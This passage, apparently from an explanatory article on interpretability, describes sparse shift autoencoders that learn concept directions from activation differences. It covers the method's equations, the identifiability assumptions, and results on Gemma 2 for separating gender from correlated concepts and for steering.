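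If gender is stored like this, steering one feature may fail for the same reason as editing one neuron, and the obstacle would be the number of features to change rather than the number of neurons. The 55 features that SHIFT removed, and the long tail of weak features for each property in Llama 3, suggest that this is a practical concern. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that editing more features together, the obvious response, can produce unexpected or degenerate text.

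### Learning from differences

Another response is to change what the autoencoder learns from. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on the difference between the activations for two texts, **δ** = **h**₂ − **h**₁, instead of on the activations themselves. Anything the two texts have in common cancels out, so the network only has to explain what changed. It computes

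**r** = W_e(**δ** − **b**) + **c**

**δ̂** = W_d**r** + **b**,

and minimises ‖**δ** − **δ̂**‖² while keeping the average of |r₁| + |r₂| + … below a set limit. Each column of W_d is a direction for steering.

The researchers proved that an idealised version of this method, which limits the number of non-zero entries in **r**, recovers the true directions, but not their order or scale. The proof assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, that the layer has at least as many neurons as there are concepts that vary, and that no two concepts always change together. The last condition matters for gender because the method could not separate gender from profession if every change from masculine to feminine in the data also changed doctor to nurse. An ordinary SAE has no such guarantee even when that condition holds.

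The method was tested on the last layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The scores below are correlations between the learned features and the true concepts, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | Existing SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs differing only in gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Pairs with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

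The gain for gender pairs is small, and these pairs were an easy case because only gender varied. The method helped most where concepts were correlated, as stereotypes and factual gender are, which makes them hard to separate. On the biographies, the shift autoencoder's score varied by about 0.21 between runs, more than its lead over the existing SAE.

Joshi and colleagues also steered the model on openings such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". Their gender direction produced mostly feminine pronouns at a lower steering strength than the existing SAE's did. They did not count side effects in that test, and they don't claim their method is better in general. On the biographies, the linear probe did best because it had the gender labels, which are easy to get for pronouns and most nouns.
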